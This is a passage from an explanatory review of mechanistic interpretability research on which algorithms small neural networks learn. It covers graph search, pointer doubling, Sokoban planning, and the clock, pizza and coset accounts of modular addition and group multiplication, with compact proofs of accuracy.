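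They then searched for a circuit among the 18,240 connections between individual neurons. Removing each connection in turn would have required 18,240 separate runs per graph, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. For every test graph they made a corrupted copy in which all edge weights were zero and the starting distances were reversed, so that the source had 1,000 and the other nodes had 0. The score for the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

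$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are neuron i's activations on the original and corrupted graphs, $\psi_j$ is neuron j, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. He and colleagues averaged the scores over nodes and graphs and took the absolute value. Their program then takes the connection with the highest score, adds the best-scoring complete route from an input to an output that passes through it, and repeats. The resulting circuit is always connected, so it can run as a small network by itself.

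The program found a circuit of ten connections. Running alone, this circuit had a relative error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. When He and colleagues removed it, the error rose above 21,000. Four more training runs produced circuits that did the same job with different neurons.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, had already worked out that the network needs at least ten non-zero parameters. It contains four two-layer MLPs, and each of the eight layers needs at least one non-zero parameter to pass anything on. The first layer of each $f_{\mathrm{Agg}}$ needs a second because it takes both a distance and an edge weight as input, which brings the total to ten. Nerem and colleagues also proved that, with a particular small set of training graphs and a penalty on the number of non-zero parameters,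 any network of this type that comes close enough to the minimum loss must carry out Bellman-Ford on graphs of any size, with a proportionally small error.

The designers had therefore fixed most of the answer in advance by supplying the minimum operation, the number of rounds, the starting distances and the rule that each node receives information only from its neighbours. Training had to find little more than an addition, and the penalty removed the more complicated ways of doing it. Even ranking the connections by the size of their weights, without running any test graphs, recovered the same ten connections. The result is a useful check on the search program because the right answer was known, but it is weak evidence that a network would learn Bellman-Ford without this help.

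A small change to the setup gave the network more to learn. In an earlier version of the experiment, He and colleagues left out the edge from each node to itself, so a node's own distance was no longer among the values in the minimum. The network then needed 17 connections, and its weights showed that $f_{\mathrm{Up}}$ had learned to make the comparison itself, using approximately

$$\min\{a, b\} = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

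where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the best offer from a neighbour is 7 and the node's own distance is 4, this gives 7 − 3 = 4. If the offer is 3, it gives 3 − 0 = 3. A catalog entry for Bellman-Ford would say only to take the minimum, so a researcher would still have to discover how the network does it.

The penalty also made the circuit easier to read. The original network was accurate on large graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but its circuit still had 73 connections. That number fell to 31 by 2,000 passes and to the final ten by 3,000. Stopping training as soon as the test error levelled off would have produced an equally accurate network that was much harder to match to the textbook algorithm.

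### Reachability without breadth-first search

Breadth-first search finds all the nodes that a source can reach. It marks the source, then repeatedly marks the neighbours of every marked node. Bellman-Ford visits nodes in the same order. A second network, which He and colleagues trained on both tasks at once, had a separate input marking the source for the search. It classified every test node correctly as reachable or unreachable. On that evidence, anyone with a catalog would have reported a match with breadth-first search.

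The circuit had only 11 connections, one more than the minimum for shortest paths alone. He and colleagues read the formula for the reachability output directly from the weights:

$$\text{score} = 2.6463 - 0.2927\,h$$

Here h is a neuron that holds a scaled copy of the shortest distance. The network labels a node reachable if the score is positive, which happens when h is below about 9. An unreachable node still has a distance near the starting value of 1,000, so its score is far below zero. The network can therefore determine reachability without breadth-first search, by applying a threshold to the distance it has already computed.

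The formula suggests that the shortcut should fail on graphs with sufficiently heavy edges. Breadth-first search ignores edge weights, but heavy edges would push h above 9 for a node reachable from the source, and the network would then classify that node as unreachable. He and colleagues point out that their large test set, which included graphs far bigger than those in training, did not expose the shortcut. The useful test would have been heavier edges rather than bigger graphs, but nobody would have known that without reading the network's weights.

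In a harder experiment, He and colleagues trained one graph network on seven tasks from the CLRS-30 collection. The circuits for Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford overlapped heavily, as did those for depth-first search and two tasks whose standard solutions rely on it. The overlap shows that the tasks share components, but not that the network runs the algorithms the tasks are named after. The first three tasks all use edge weights, which could explain much of their overlap. The network also scored only 36% on depth-first search on graphs larger than those in training.

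### Pointer doubling

A graph network sends information only along the edges of its input, so it can move distance information just one edge per layer. Transformers have no such restriction, which allows faster methods such as pointer doubling, a standard technique in parallel computing.

Suppose nine items, numbered 0 to 8, form a chain with eight links. Each item points to the next, and the last points to itself. Following the chain from item 0 to the end takes eight steps. In pointer doubling, every item replaces its pointer in each round with the pointer of the item it currently points to:

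$$p^{(r+1)}(i) = p^{(r)}\left(p^{(r)}(i)\right)$$

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to, at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Item 0 reaches the end in three rounds. The Hillis-Steele scan also doubles its reach each round, but how far back it reads is fixed for each round, whereas in pointer doubling the place to read from depends on the data. The table also gives a causal test. Item 0 makes its last jump by reading item 4's pointer, so changing that pointer after round 2 should change item 0's answer, while changing item 1's should not.

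Sanford and colleagues use pointer doubling to construct a transformer that makes k successive lookups in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. They also trained transformers with two to six layers on up to 16 lookups, in sequences of 100 tokens drawn from a four-letter alphabet. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of lookups a network could manage. With four layers, the error was 1.5% for four lookups and 22% for eight. With five layers, it was 3.7% for eight and 41% for 16. A sixth layer reduced the error for 16 to 6.2%, which a network making one lookup per layer could not achieve. By the formula, four layers should be enough for seven lookups, but the error was 11%, so the threshold was not perfectly sharp.

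Sanford and colleagues also compared the attention patterns of trained networks with their construction, in which layers 2 to 6 attend to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 lookups away. On one example, the heads they selected from those layers of a trained six-layer network attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 lookups away. Averages over ten examples also showed deeper heads attending more lookups away. A four-layer network that failed at 16 lookups had no heads that clearly attended many lookups away.

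The jumps clearly grow from layer to layer, as in pointer doubling, but on a schedule not found in textbooks. The evidence is behavioural, supported by a correlation between attention patterns and lookups. Sanford and colleagues did not intervene on the heads, and they describe the single-example comparison as inconclusive. A swap like the one on item 4 would show whether the network uses these intermediate lookups as the algorithm requires.

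### Path merging

A node in a general graph may have several successors, unlike an item in a chain, so a single pointer is not enough. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers on this harder problem. The input lists the edges of a directed graph without cycles, followed by a start node and a goal node, and the network must output the next node on a path between them. The main models had six layers with one attention head each, and every position could attend to every other.

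Saparov and colleagues propose that the network stores, at each node's position, the set of nodes reachable from it. Suppose the graph contains the chain A → B → C → D → E and each node's set starts with itself and its successor. A's set is {A, B} and B's is {B, C}, so merging them gives A the set {A, B, C}. Meanwhile, C merges its set with D's to get {C, D, E}. In the next layer, A merges its set with C's, and the result covers the whole chain. All nodes merge sets in parallel, so the distance covered can double with each layer. The search can also run backwards, with each node storing the nodes that can reach it.

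This method is closely related to a textbook algorithm that finds all reachable pairs of nodes by repeatedly squaring a matrix of connections. But here attention determines which sets the transformer merges, so each merge can depend on the particular graph.

To test the idea, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation separately for each input. They set individual attention weights to zero or to the largest value in the row, and kept those whose change noticeably affected the answer or a later important operation. For each weight they kept, they replaced one node's label or erased one position in the input to find which information had caused that attention. They then joined the operations they could explain into a graph leading from the input to the answer. An input counted as explained by path merging if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the correct path to the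 final position.

By this measure, path merging explained 92% to 99% of inputs for a network trained on a balanced mixture of easy and hard searches. It explained at most 5% for an untrained network, so the measure does not detect path merging in every network. But it may still count too many inputs as explained. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, which rarely need a long search, answered only 26% of five-step searches correctly, yet path merging "explained" 88% of a sample of them. The measure shows that information about the path reaches the output, but not that the network uses it to choose the right node.

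The networks also did not merge as efficiently as they could have. In the balanced network, only 69% to 86% of the merges joined the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues explain that the network had more layers than it needed, so training did not require it to double its reach every time. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps was still 96% accurate at 14 steps but fell to 53% at 17. Predictions based on a catalog entry with full doubling would have been too high for the longer searches.

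Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs were harder to learn. They trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points at each graph size, and by 50 nodes hardly any learned the task. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, increasing the parameter count from 0.9 million to 60 million did not consistently reduce the number of examples needed. The algorithm could handle these graphs, so the failure lies in training. They suggest that scale alone will not solve the problem, but their largest model was tiny compared with current language models, and they allow that much larger ones might behave differently.

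A transformer that outputs one node at a time can also run depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. Saparov and colleagues found that three-layer networks could learn this for every graph size they tried, though it became harder as the graphs grew. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that two-layer transformers can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen training data and apply it to new graphs. They also constructed deeper transformers that look ahead before choosing a branch. With k layers, these look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 for six layers and 17 for seven. The construction shows what deeper transformers can represent, but the proof about learning covers only two layers.

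### Backward chaining

A transformer trained to find paths can learn a method other than path merging at every node. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a chosen leaf. The model got 99.7% of unseen trees right. It mainly used backward chaining, a standard symbolic AI technique that works back from the goal. This suits trees well because a node may have two children but has at most one parent, so working up from the leaf requires no choices.

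In one example, a tree contains the path 10 → 3 → 1 → 15 → 9, where 10 is the root and 9 is the goal. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position for 9 also holds 15. The head also copies the goal, 9, to the final position. In layer 2, the head at the final position finds the edge that ends in 9 and copies its start, 15. Layer 3 finds 1 in the same way, and layer 4 finds 3. Since 3 is directly below the root, it is the correct next step. Brinkmann and colleagues named these heads deduction heads, and five layers of them can climb at most five levels of the tree.

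Their main evidence comes from causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right and checks whether the model still works. For instance, if the layer 3 head writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept nearly all its performance after such replacements. On longer paths, the explanation still held for most of what the first four layers did, but replacing the outputs of the last two heads made the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

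The model handles longer paths by building additional chains in parallel. It stores them at positions with no other useful content, such as those of commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If the final position holds B → C → goal and a register holds A → E → B, the model can join the two at B. The edge list comes before the goal in the input, and this model reads only earlier tokens, so it has to build the registers' chains without information about the goal. A probe recovered these chains from the registers with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false items) of about 93%. Replacing the registers' contents had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little on five-step paths, and a large effect on longer ones.

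When neither method is enough, the model uses a heuristic. Its last two heads attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of the node at its end and raises the score of the node at its start. Because the heads skip the edges to the current node's children, those children are not penalised, and their scores rise if they have children of their own. The heuristic therefore favours children that are not leaves, which is a good guess when the goal is still far away. Brinkmann and colleagues worked out this rule by tracing how the two heads contribute to the output, so this part of their analysis is closer to a weight-level account.

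A researcher could have found backward chaining in a textbook, but not the registers or the preference for children with descendants. Testing backward chaining only on short paths would have given nearly perfect results and missed the other two. The training data listed edges in random order, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that listed them from the leaves up. They report only preliminary signs that the model does much the same with other orders.

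The merging step resembles the one Saparov and colleagues found, although their model merged sets throughout the graph and this one mostly moves up one level at a time. The two studies differ in the kind of graph, the training data and whether positions can attend to later tokens. No experiment has isolated which of these differences matters. A catalog should therefore list joining two partial paths as a component that several algorithms can share.

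### Two-way search in Sokoban

The networks so far were given graph problems as tasks. A recurrent network called DRC instead learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. DRC learned by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and error without an explicit model of how moves change the board. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer applies the same small filters at every square, so all parts of the board update together.

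*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used probes to read future moves from the network's activations. It also found that these plans improve with extra computation, and that the network learned to pace around before acting. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The decoded directions formed routes that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues say this strongly resembles parallel bidirectional search, a textbook method in which two searches start at opposite ends and meet in the middle.

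That resemblance rests on looking at examples. Bush and colleagues tested the plans themselves causally. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the probes' directions to the activations to make the network choose the long one. This worked 90% to 99% of the time for the player's route and 56% to 81% for a box's route, depending on the layer. Random directions worked much less often. The network therefore acts on the plans, but these interventions do not show how it constructs them.

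Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, filled much of that gap by analyzing the network's weights. They found that many of the network's channels, grids of activations the size of the board, represent a direction. High activation at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right, so they could read most of the plan without probes. Erasing what these 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

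Because each channel has a meaning, the filters that connect channels also have meanings. Some filters start short routes next to boxes and targets. Others extend a route by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and weaker filters turn the route at corners. At walls and other obstacles, the network writes negative values, which the same extension filters carry back along the route, erasing it. When two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this suppression by removing the filters between two competing directions, after which both routes stayed active.

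Textbooks already described bidirectional search, but the standard version does not abandon dead ends or settle ties in this way. The network's preference for short routes is also unusual. Training slightly penalized every move, yet the path channels do not record a route's length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to predict how to make the network choose the longer of two routes, and it did. They also strengthened the extension filters by a factor of 1.4, which let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

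This is a partial weight-level match. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they analysed only one network in detail, though they found the main mechanisms in four others. Each filter covers only a 3×3 block of squares, so the network has to search the board in small steps and cannot make the long jumps of pointer doubling. A researcher could have ruled out pointer doubling from the architecture alone, but would have needed to read the filters to learn how the network erases a bad route.

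## When several algorithms fit: modular addition and group multiplication

Since 2023, researchers have explained networks trained on modular addition in at least four ways, each with good evidence. These networks receive two numbers, a and b, and have to output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed modulus p. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, or 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The task is small enough that researchers can see exactly where they disagree, and in several places the explanations are compatible.

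### Adding angles on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early but did badly on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the remaining pairs right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

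Inside the network, every component's output was periodic in a and b. The embedding placed each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles:

$$\begin{aligned}\cos(w(a+b)) &= \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)\\ \sin(w(a+b)) &= \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)\end{aligned}$$

To score a candidate answer c, the network turns the result back by the angle wc:

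$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Later work named this method the clock.

With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next best. If k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one higher scores about −2, because the five cosines are all close to 1 only at the right answer.

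The weights support much of this account. The map from the MLP's neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

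These results show that the network has the cosine and sine of the summed angle after the MLP, but not how it multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb) to get there. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together, and most of the later disagreement is about this step.

### Averaging points inside the circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59 and changed the attention. In one version, attention always gave equal weight to both numbers, so it could average their embeddings but not multiply them. The network still placed the numbers on circles and learned the task perfectly.

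The average of two points on a circle is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 and the midpoint of 12 and 1 both lie on the line at 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1, which is the sum modulo 12 of both pairs. The lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza.

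An MLP can double an angle using only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| never differs from cos 2t by more than 0.17. The resulting score is approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are, so the two methods have different patterns of error.

| Difference between the inputs (p = 59) | Clock | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 |
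|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.698 | 0.027 |
| 29 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.999 |

Numbers that differ by 29 are almost opposite each other on the frequency-1 circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The right answer's score is so small there that a little noise can change the result. A second frequency puts the same two numbers next to each other, which suggests why a network would run the pizza algorithm at several frequencies at once.

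Zhong and colleagues found this pattern when they kept only one circle in the embeddings. The equal-attention network then got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference in this way, and it reached 100% with three circles.

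Zhong and colleagues also compared the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. The clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's, and the two effects usually differ. In the pizza, they should be the same. The similarity was 99% in the equal-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. They also mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between pizza-like and clock-like networks. Wider networks needed more of the ordinary attention to become clocks.

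Many networks fell into neither group. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers and about a tenth of the deeper ones had clearly circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. A catalog that listed both the clock and the pizza would still not cover most of the networks they trained.

### The MLP as numerical integration

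Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every input and checked that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how it does so in networks with equal attention. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, and its response peaks at an angle φ, called its phase. The neuron's effect on the scores had a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

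As the number of neurons grows, their combined output approaches an integral over all phases. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

To see why, let θ = φ + w(a+b)/2 and D = w(a+b−c). The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − D), which equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine part cancels because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ. Since ReLU(cos θ) is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, what remains is

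$$\cos D\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos D$$

A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, a method called quadrature. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its phase setting the height and its weights setting the width. The absolute-value formula that Zhong and colleagues gave as an example is the same sum with eight evenly spaced neurons.

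This description let Yip and colleagues bound the error without running the network on every input. They split the ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to describe exactly, and an absolute-value part. The curve for the absolute-value part never has a slope steeper than 2, so treating it as flat across a rectangle causes an error of at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase, added up across the rectangle. This bound does not depend on a, b or c, so one calculation covers every input, in time proportional to the number of neurons. They also added a small term to the bound for phases that were not exactly doubled.

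For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main network, the guaranteed upper bound on relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. An error of 1 would be as large as the quantity the MLP has to compute, so a bound below 1 is informative, but this one is loose. The researchers say they cannot yet account efficiently for errors in neighbouring rectangles that cancel out.

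Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had the same main frequency on the input and output sides of every neuron. In those 100, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies.

Comparing only output scores can also suggest the wrong algorithm. The same networks had equal attention and could not run the clock as described, yet the clock formula fitted their scores better than the pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The pizza formula fitted better (0.99 against 0.85) only after Yip and colleagues isolated the absolute-value part of the ReLU.

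They traced the discrepancy to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency. This signal adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)). When the inputs are opposite each other, the first cosine is −1, so the term raises the right answer's score where the pizza component is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed similar helper circles and called them accompanying pizzas. A catalog should therefore list the dependence on a − b as a signature of the pizza component rather than of the whole network, which may have learned to correct it.

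### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The Chinese remainder theorem states that a number's remainders after division by suitable factors of the modulus identify the number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two cosets overlap only at 10.

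McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use this theorem exactly. With a modulus of 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, so it picks out exact cosets. The networks were more likely to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that matched no coset, and both kinds of neuron behaved alike, so the researchers loosened their hypothesis.

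Their replacement is the approximate coset. With the prime modulus 67, a neuron of frequency 11 responds almost identically to 0, 6 and 61. Its responses to 12 and 55 are slightly less similar to its response to 0, and so on in steps of 6. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the network adds up the evidence from several groupings so that one answer stands out.

This account predicts that if the scores are sums of cosines with random frequencies, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their theorem, four random frequencies modulo 59 give the right answer a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time, and doubling the modulus adds only about 0.6 to the number of frequencies needed. Networks in the clock, pizza and MLP families followed a logarithmic curve closely across a wide range of moduli. But in MLPs with one hidden layer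 and no learned embedding, the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues could switch between the two patterns by adding depth or a learned embedding, but they don't know why this works.

The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is loose. The theorem splits a modulus into smaller factors, but most earlier studies used prime moduli, which can't be split. An approximate coset can also be very large, because the positive half of a cosine covers 33 of the 67 numbers. "Adding up evidence from a few random frequencies" would describe the method almost as well. The logarithmic prediction is more useful than the name because networks could have failed to match it.

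Many of the same researchers later downloaded one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had classified as clocks and looked at the inputs to its MLP (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). The points for one frequency formed a filled disc, as in the pizza network, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. They should have formed a circle if attention had already multiplied the embeddings. Hundreds of other trained networks showed the same similarity. The exception was an architecture that passed the two embeddings to the MLP side by side, without adding them. Its points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the disc is a flattened version of that torus.

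They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Part of their argument is a theorem that assumes each first-layer neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b. This assumption already excludes the clock, so the theorem adds little unless real neurons satisfy the assumption. The measurements suggest that they mostly do, and the disc is direct evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem.

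The finding is compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues measured. They found the cosine and sine of the summed angle after the MLP, where the pizza algorithm would also produce them. The gradient difference Zhong and colleagues found is also real, but it may come from attention weights that change with the inputs, even if the network does not use them to multiply. The claim that attention does the multiplication before the MLP is now doubtful.

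### Matrices or cosets?

A similar dispute arose over groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. The permutations from the state-tracking experiments are an example. The networks in this dispute have one hidden layer, and they take two elements of a group and output their combination. Most of the evidence comes from S5, the group of permutations of five objects.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representations, a standard tool from algebra. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, or ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). An irreducible representation cannot be split into smaller ones. In their account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and gives each candidate z the score

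$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(xy)\,\rho(z^{-1})\right) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1})$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. In the standard four-dimensional representation of S5, the trace is one less than the number of objects a permutation leaves in place. The right answer scores 4, because undoing it leaves all five objects where they started. An answer that is wrong by one swap scores 2. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), the clock's score. Chughtai and colleagues had therefore generalised the clock's formula to every finite group, using an algorithm that they had not found in earlier literature.

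The network they studied most closely used only two irreducible representations, the standard one and the sign, which records a permutation's parity. These accounted for all the variance in the embeddings and 85% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers replaced the relevant activations with exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%. But ρ(xy) explained only about 11% of the variance in the neurons assigned to the standard representation, and most of the rest came from ρ(x) and ρ(y) separately. Removing the small ρ(xy) component destroyed the network's performance. How a layer of ReLUs produces this component remained largely unexplained.

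Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on S5 and S6 in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's two inputs took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a coset, here a set of permutations that do the same thing to a particular object.

In their example, a neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves the object in first place to fifth place. Suppose the first permutation moves that object to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place i to fifth place. The combination moves the object from first to fifth exactly when i = j. The neuron's first input is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as j goes from 1 to 5, and its second input is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as i goes from 1 to 5. The inputs sum to zero when i = j. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out a move from first to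 fifth. A negative sum is also evidence against the move, but the ReLU turns it into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Tests for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

Stander and colleagues took this as evidence against the earlier account, and McCracken and colleagues later called it a refutation. Both groups had studied the same architecture on the same task. Stander and colleagues wrote that being confident about one's conclusions is "incredibly difficult" even in such a simple setting.

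### The structure beneath both

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices and the cosets belong to the same mechanism. The networks had learned what the paper calls a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange. For S4, the permutations of four objects, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Every matrix in the representation rotates or reflects the tetrahedron onto itself, so each corner lands on a corner. For the standard representation of S5, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions form a ρ-set.

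Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, v and v′, and all the neurons in a circuit share one direction u. After a change of variables, the circuit's score for z is

$$-\sum_{v,\,v'} v^\top \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,v'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[u^\top(v-v')\right]$$

For S5 we can check by hand that this works. If the five vectors have length 1, the product of a vector with itself is 1, and the product of two different ones is −1/4. If z is the right answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity. The pairs with v = v′ would lower the score, but their ReLU is zero, and each of the other pairs adds a quarter of its ReLU. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some vectors onto others. For those pairs the product rises from −1/4 to 1, which lowers the score. As long as u gives the five vectors different values, at least one of those pairs has a positive ReLU, so the right answer always scores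 highest.

The formula accounts for both earlier observations. The neurons' weights are entries of a representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues saw. Because each vector can land in only five places, a neuron's inputs take only five values, as Stander and colleagues saw. Their 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the values that u gives to the five vectors. But the coset account did not specify which values a neuron uses or whether different neurons use the same ones. The neurons must share values, because otherwise the score would depend on x and y in ways other than through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$.

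The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found, over 50 training runs, that networks learned the standard representation much more often than a variant called standard-sign. This was puzzling because both have four dimensions and the variant performs better for a given size of weights. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for standard-sign. With one neuron per pair of vectors, a circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for standard-sign. The order in which networks favour the representations of S5 follows the size of these sets, not the dimension of the representations.

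### Compact proofs

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee the network's accuracy without checking every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the method on small attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a list. It found that better explanations gave shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the guarantee could be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

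For a network trained on S5, the proof works as follows.

1. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. The ρ-set formula depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and running the network once is enough.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
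4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

For example, if the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network and the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also get that pair right. The program doesn't assume that the explanation is correct. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network will usually be far from the real one, and the accuracy the program can guarantee falls towards zero.

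Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks. Using the ρ-set account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and the advantage should grow with larger groups. Using the coset account, they got a lower bound of 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful bound from either earlier account alone.

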